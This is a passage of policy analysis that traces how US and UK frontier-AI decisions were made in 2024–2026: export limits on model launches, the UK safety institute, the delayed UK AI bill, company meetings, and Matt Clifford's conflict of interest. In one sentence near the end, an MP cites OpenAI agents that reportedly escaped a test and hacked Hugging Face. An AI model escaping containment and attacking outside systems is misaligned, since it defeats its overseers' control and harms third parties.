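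The government's treatment of OpenAI helps distinguish between the two explanations, security and hostility. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news" in a public post. Nine days earlier, he had been photographed talking with Trump at the G7 summit in France. OpenAI had no similar feud with the administration, so hostility doesn't easily explain the limit on its launch. Hostility might still explain why Anthropic got a binding order and OpenAI a request, but OpenAI had also just seen what could happen to a company that refused. Security therefore seems more likely to be the main reason for intervening, though the evidence doesn't explain the harsher treatment of Anthropic.

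Public opinion is the explanation for the June decisions with the least direct evidence. Axios described Trump as balancing light regulation against growing anti-AI feeling, including in his own party, and this feeling may have made intervention easier. But none of these accounts connects the decisions to a poll, and the government kept its rules secret, which makes it less likely that it was trying to win over voters.

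By late June, some in the industry wished for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Critics on the left and right concluded that voluntary review had become compulsory in practice. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto licensing regime, as did the Center for American Progress. Sacks's warning in May was therefore a reasonable forecast, though the Commerce Department used export controls rather than the order he had tried to stop.

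The administration reportedly finished its detailed framework for voluntary review in early August. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, reported that the framework was still unpublished, leaving it unclear which models it covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments. Without the text, outsiders cannot compare the framework with what OpenAI, Anthropic or any scientist had requested. Several senators have written to the administration asking for information about it, which may lead to the release of the drafts needed for process tracing.

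## United Kingdom: the safety institute, the delayed bill and the growth plan

By early December 2026 the British government had still not published a bill on frontier AI, so analysts cannot compare drafts as they can for the EU AI Act and California's laws. They have to rely on announcements, released notes of ministers' meetings, and letters between ministers and MPs.

### Who proposed the safety institute

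On 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, Rishi Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced models. The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government had funded with £100 million that April. The taskforce was originally meant to help Britain build and adopt safe AI, but by the autumn it was mainly studying the risks of models built by others.

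The idea of a public body that examines AI models is older than the taskforce. In a 2021 paper, Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an early version of it, in which governments would learn to measure and monitor AI systems themselves.

*A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), published on 13 June 2023, was a closer match. It proposed a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, to "test, understand and control" AI. Blair is a former Labour prime minister and Hague a former Conservative leader. The report came from Blair's policy institute, whose major donors include Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, so an analyst should flag this funding tie.

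| Proposal of 13 June 2023 | What the government did |
|---|---|
| A state laboratory to test frontier models | Announced the institute on 26 October |
| Companies pledge access to their models | Announced such a pledge on 12 June |
| The taskforce's head reports directly to the prime minister | Appointed a head on those terms on 18 June |
| Compulsory testing for the largest companies, by international agreement | Not adopted |

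The access pledge came a day before the report, so the published text can't have produced it. The report probably didn't shape the new head's terms either, because five days is a short time to choose someone and settle the terms. But Blair and Hague may have shared their ideas with ministers earlier, and the proposal for a laboratory came four months before the institute. There is moderate evidence that they helped turn a temporary taskforce into a permanent testing body.

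Scientists had more direct control over the taskforce's work. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI. Two academics, Yarin Gal of Oxford and David Krueger of Cambridge, joined as research directors. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had written in the Financial Times that April that companies should slow the race to build "God-like AI". He had invested in Anthropic, and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built models like Anthropic's.

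The company heads discussed existential threats with Sunak in May and promised access to their models in June. None of the leading companies publicly opposed the institute, so their support can't show who was responsible for it. Sunak also had his own reasons, since hosting a summit gave Britain a distinctive role after Brexit. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), says a House of Lords committee had suggested in 2018 that Britain convene a global summit on AI. There is strong evidence that outside researchers shaped the institute's early work, but only weak evidence that company heads originated the institute. Still, the institute needed the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models.

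### The access companies promised and gave

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised Sunak "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. At Bletchley, companies and governments agreed to work together on testing models before and after release, but neither commitment was legally binding.

Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet let the institute test their models before release. By the end of that year, working with its American counterpart, the institute had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

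Anthropic may have refused at the US government's request. A month later, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a report that the Trump administration had asked developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, not to share new models with the institute before release. The administration had since withdrawn the request, but it could explain Anthropic's decision if it was in force in September. Either way, a British minister couldn't have compelled the company to hand over the model.

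In a separate decision on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* describes released records of three meetings between Kyle and Anthropic, on 6 January, 10 February and 21 March. At one of the meetings, he explained the decision to rename the institute.

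Ministers normally explain decisions they have already made, so this record is evidence that Anthropic was informed of the change, not that it asked for it. If the conversation took place in March, the company may have learned of the new name from the news. American pressure is a more plausible cause. Vice President JD Vance attacked AI regulation at the Paris summit on 11 February, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. But the change came only three days later, which is very little time to redesign an institute, and its researchers already worked on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Whatever the cause, scientists who studied discrimination lost influence, as rights groups did over the EU's Code of Practice.

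### The promised law

Labour entered the July 2024 election clearly committed to regulating the companies building the most powerful AI models. Its later statements became steadily less definite.

| Date | Commitment or delay |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Labour's manifesto promises "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models |
| 17 July 2024 | The King's Speech promises to "seek to establish" legislation, but the government lists no AI bill |
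| November 2024 | Kyle says that legislation will come within a year |
| February 2025 | The Guardian reports that ministers have delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration |
| June 2025 | Kyle plans a broader bill, also covering copyright, for the next session of Parliament |
| 23 September 2026 | The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promises only to consider all options |
| October 2026 | The government proposes powers over AI companies in a cyber security bill |
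| 6 December 2026 | The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejects a frontier AI law |

In a reply to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham instead promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to develop a global code. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, require incident reports or halt a release.

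Reynolds rejected a legal duty to test models before release. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. His main concern, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026), was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator.

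### Four explanations for the delay

The government's wish to align with the United States best explains the first postponement. Kyle was still promising legislation in November 2024. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and within five weeks anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that the government was delaying the bill to stay aligned with the new administration. The timing supports their account.

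Events in 2026 gave British ministers better reason to worry about access. The American export controls of June cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models within hours, and Washington's request to developers directly threatened the institute's work. But alignment with Washington is a less convincing explanation for Reynolds's position in December. By then the Trump administration had dropped the request, and its AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. A government that simply followed Washington could have introduced its own reporting duty.

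The desire for growth is harder to date. Jirotka and Grieman (2025), two Oxford researchers, wrote in the New Statesman that ministers seemed afraid of "hobbling a potential cash cow". That fits the government's pursuit of AI investment, which had already begun when ministers promised the law. They commissioned a growth plan nine days after the King's Speech. The desire for growth probably made ministers cautious throughout, but it doesn't explain why they changed course in early 2025.

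A shortage of parliamentary time may have contributed to the delay that spring, when the government was fighting the House of Lords over copyright and AI in a data bill. Opponents could have reopened that dispute by amending an AI bill. But the data bill passed in June 2025, and a new session of Parliament began in 2026 without a frontier AI bill.

Ministers also sought new powers in October 2026. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Ministers could decide when to use these powers, whereas the duty that Reynolds rejected would apply to every new frontier model. The clause weakens the argument that ministers were afraid to legislate at all. It is not yet clear how a British minister would enforce it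 against a company in California.

The evidence of company pressure comes mainly from Kyle's meetings. On 24 July 2024, a week after the King's Speech, he met Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for 25 minutes with half a dozen officials. According to the record that Democracy for Sale obtained, Hassabis agreed to act as a "sense check" from industry on the government's work on "AI opportunities, legislation and safety". He therefore had a chance to comment on the planned law while officials were working on it.

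The record is evidence of access but not of uptake or influence, because it does not show that Hassabis commented on a draft, asked for a delay or changed anyone's mind. The phrase "sense check" could mean anything from a courtesy to a veto. The timing also matters, because Kyle was still promising the law four months later.

Kyle's department also held a round table on AI regulation on 14 August 2024 with Google, Amazon Web Services, the Startup Coalition and others. DSIT's *FOI2025-00300*, an official release of meeting papers, includes notes taken at meetings with Microsoft and Meta, but for the round table it includes only the briefing that officials prepared. The briefing can show what officials expected the companies to want, but not what the companies asked for or how officials responded.

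The evidence that companies lobbied ministers into the delay is therefore weak. But the companies may not have needed to lobby, since Reynolds's argument rests on their control of models that Britain wants to use. Ritchie and colleagues had noted in 2025 that Britain lacked both America's direct influence over AI companies and the EU's market power. Britain's dependence on the companies' models gives them leverage that won't appear in records of meetings. It also gives the American government leverage, and a minister who fears losing access to the models need not distinguish between pressure from the companies and pressure from Washington.

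The advocates of a law included many people from outside the AI industry. Ritchie and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced developers, and the head of MI6 called for pre-release testing to become normal. Support also came from within the industry. On the day of Reynolds's interview, Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, went further and called for a pause in AI training. The advocates have been vocal, but so far they have not secured a law.

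### The growth plan and earlier requests

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan of 13 January 2025 at Kyle's request. *Starmer's race to AI-fy public services* (Narayanan, 2025) notes that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, accepted all 50 recommendations, and argues that the industry had unprecedented influence over the government's policies. Many of the plan's main recommendations had appeared elsewhere first.

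| Recommendation | Earlier proposals |
|---|---|
| Increase public computing power for AI twentyfold by 2030 | Blair and Hague asked in 2023 for ten times the planned increase |
| Create AI growth zones with faster planning approval and power for data centres | Labour's manifesto promised to remove planning barriers; Google called for more data centres in September 2024 |
| Build a National Data Library | Labour's manifesto; Blair and Hague proposed public data sets |
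| Make it easier to train AI on copyrighted material | Google asked for this in September 2024 |
| Keep supporting the safety institute | Existing policy |

Google's requests match two of these recommendations, but Labour had promised easier planning for data centres before Google published its paper. The computing proposal served academics as well as companies, because university researchers use the public machines. The copyright recommendation is the most likely to reflect company influence, but Google was one of several companies asking for the same change, and the government had already opened its own consultation when the plan appeared.

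Copyright also shows why acceptance of a recommendation is a poor measure of success. AI companies got their request for a copyright change into an official plan, but the government's preferred exception met fierce opposition from creators and had not become law by October 2026. Narayan argued that existing copyright rules made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this was an overstatement, because developers can train on licensed material and those who use unlicensed material usually risk a lawsuit rather than prosecution.

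The later agreements with AI companies are easier to connect to meetings. Officials met Anthropic in mid-December 2024 to discuss how its AI agents might work in public services, according to UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services*. In February 2025 the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore that use. The released records show that Anthropic had requested a meeting with Kyle and Starmer, so its access came partly from its own effort. Kyle discussed digital government with OpenAI on 10 February, and OpenAI signed a similar agreement in July.

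This sequence is some evidence that the companies' approaches helped them win partnerships, but two parties that intend to sign an agreement have to meet anyway. Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, also signed an agreement that summer, as Britain was strengthening its ties with Canada. The government seems to have wanted several suppliers, and might have signed similar agreements whichever company asked first.

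None of the three agreements was legally binding, and none exempted a company from regulation. A government that relies on a company's products may still become reluctant to regulate it. A researcher could test this by looking for advice to ministers that mentioned the agreements as a reason to delay the bill.

Another released record shows that in September 2024 Kyle told Amazon Web Services he "would advocate" for the company with the Competition and Markets Authority. Later that month the authority dropped its inquiry into Amazon's investment in Anthropic. The evidence that Kyle affected this decision is weak. The timing is consistent with his having helped, but no released document shows him raising the inquiry with the authority. The authority said it dropped the inquiry because the deal was too small in Britain to fall under its merger powers. It also continued to investigate Amazon's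 cloud business.

### Matt Clifford's change of category

In February 2025 Clifford, as the government's AI adviser, attended several of Kyle's meetings, including those with Sam Altman and Hassabis. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Clifford would be its managing director of international affairs, responsible for relations with governments outside North America. A count that assigns each person to one category for the whole period would misclassify either his earlier meetings or his later ones.

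| Period | Role | Category under the main-post rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit; chair of the research agency ARIA | Neither group; flag his technology investments |
| July 2024 to mid-2025 | Author of the growth plan, then AI adviser to Starmer | Neither group; same flag |
| From September 2026 | Managing director at Anthropic | Lab executive; flag the ARIA post until 6 November |

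The flag matters because Clifford held almost 500 business interests, mainly in technology and AI, according to Democracy for Sale. Those interests are a reason to examine his advice closely, but his later job at Anthropic is not evidence that he wrote the plan for the company. He left the adviser's post more than a year before Anthropic announced his appointment. Letters or messages from before January 2025 about a job there would change that assessment.

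Darling (2026) makes a different criticism in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI Strategy*, arguing that British start-ups now have to compete with a lobbyist who was supposed to be their champion. That criticism concerns Anthropic's future access rather than the advice Clifford gave ministers.

Other people have moved between categories too. Jade Leung, who succeeded Clifford as adviser, had studied AI governance at Oxford before working for OpenAI and then the safety institute. Sunak took advisory posts at Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, two years after announcing the institute. Their jobs outside government are not evidence of how they acted in it, but putting either of them in one fixed category would be misleading.

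Clifford initially planned to remain chair of ARIA, which funds AI research. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the government how it had assessed the conflict of interest. She also asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

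McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied on 18 September, leaving the questions on AI safety to Narayan. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and had agreed in August that he could stay if he took no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help it. On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, but he would remain until 6 November. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight.

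*Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) gives two accounts of the resignation. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced Clifford out, while Clifford said he chose to leave so that his new job would not distract from ARIA's work. The dates favour the Guardian's account. Officials had known about the conflict for more than a month and had cleared him to stay, but he resigned four days after the public found out and two days after Onwurah's letter. The evidence that public criticism changed the outcome is fairly strong, but newspapers and several MPs were applying pressure at the same time, so the letter alone may not have been enough.
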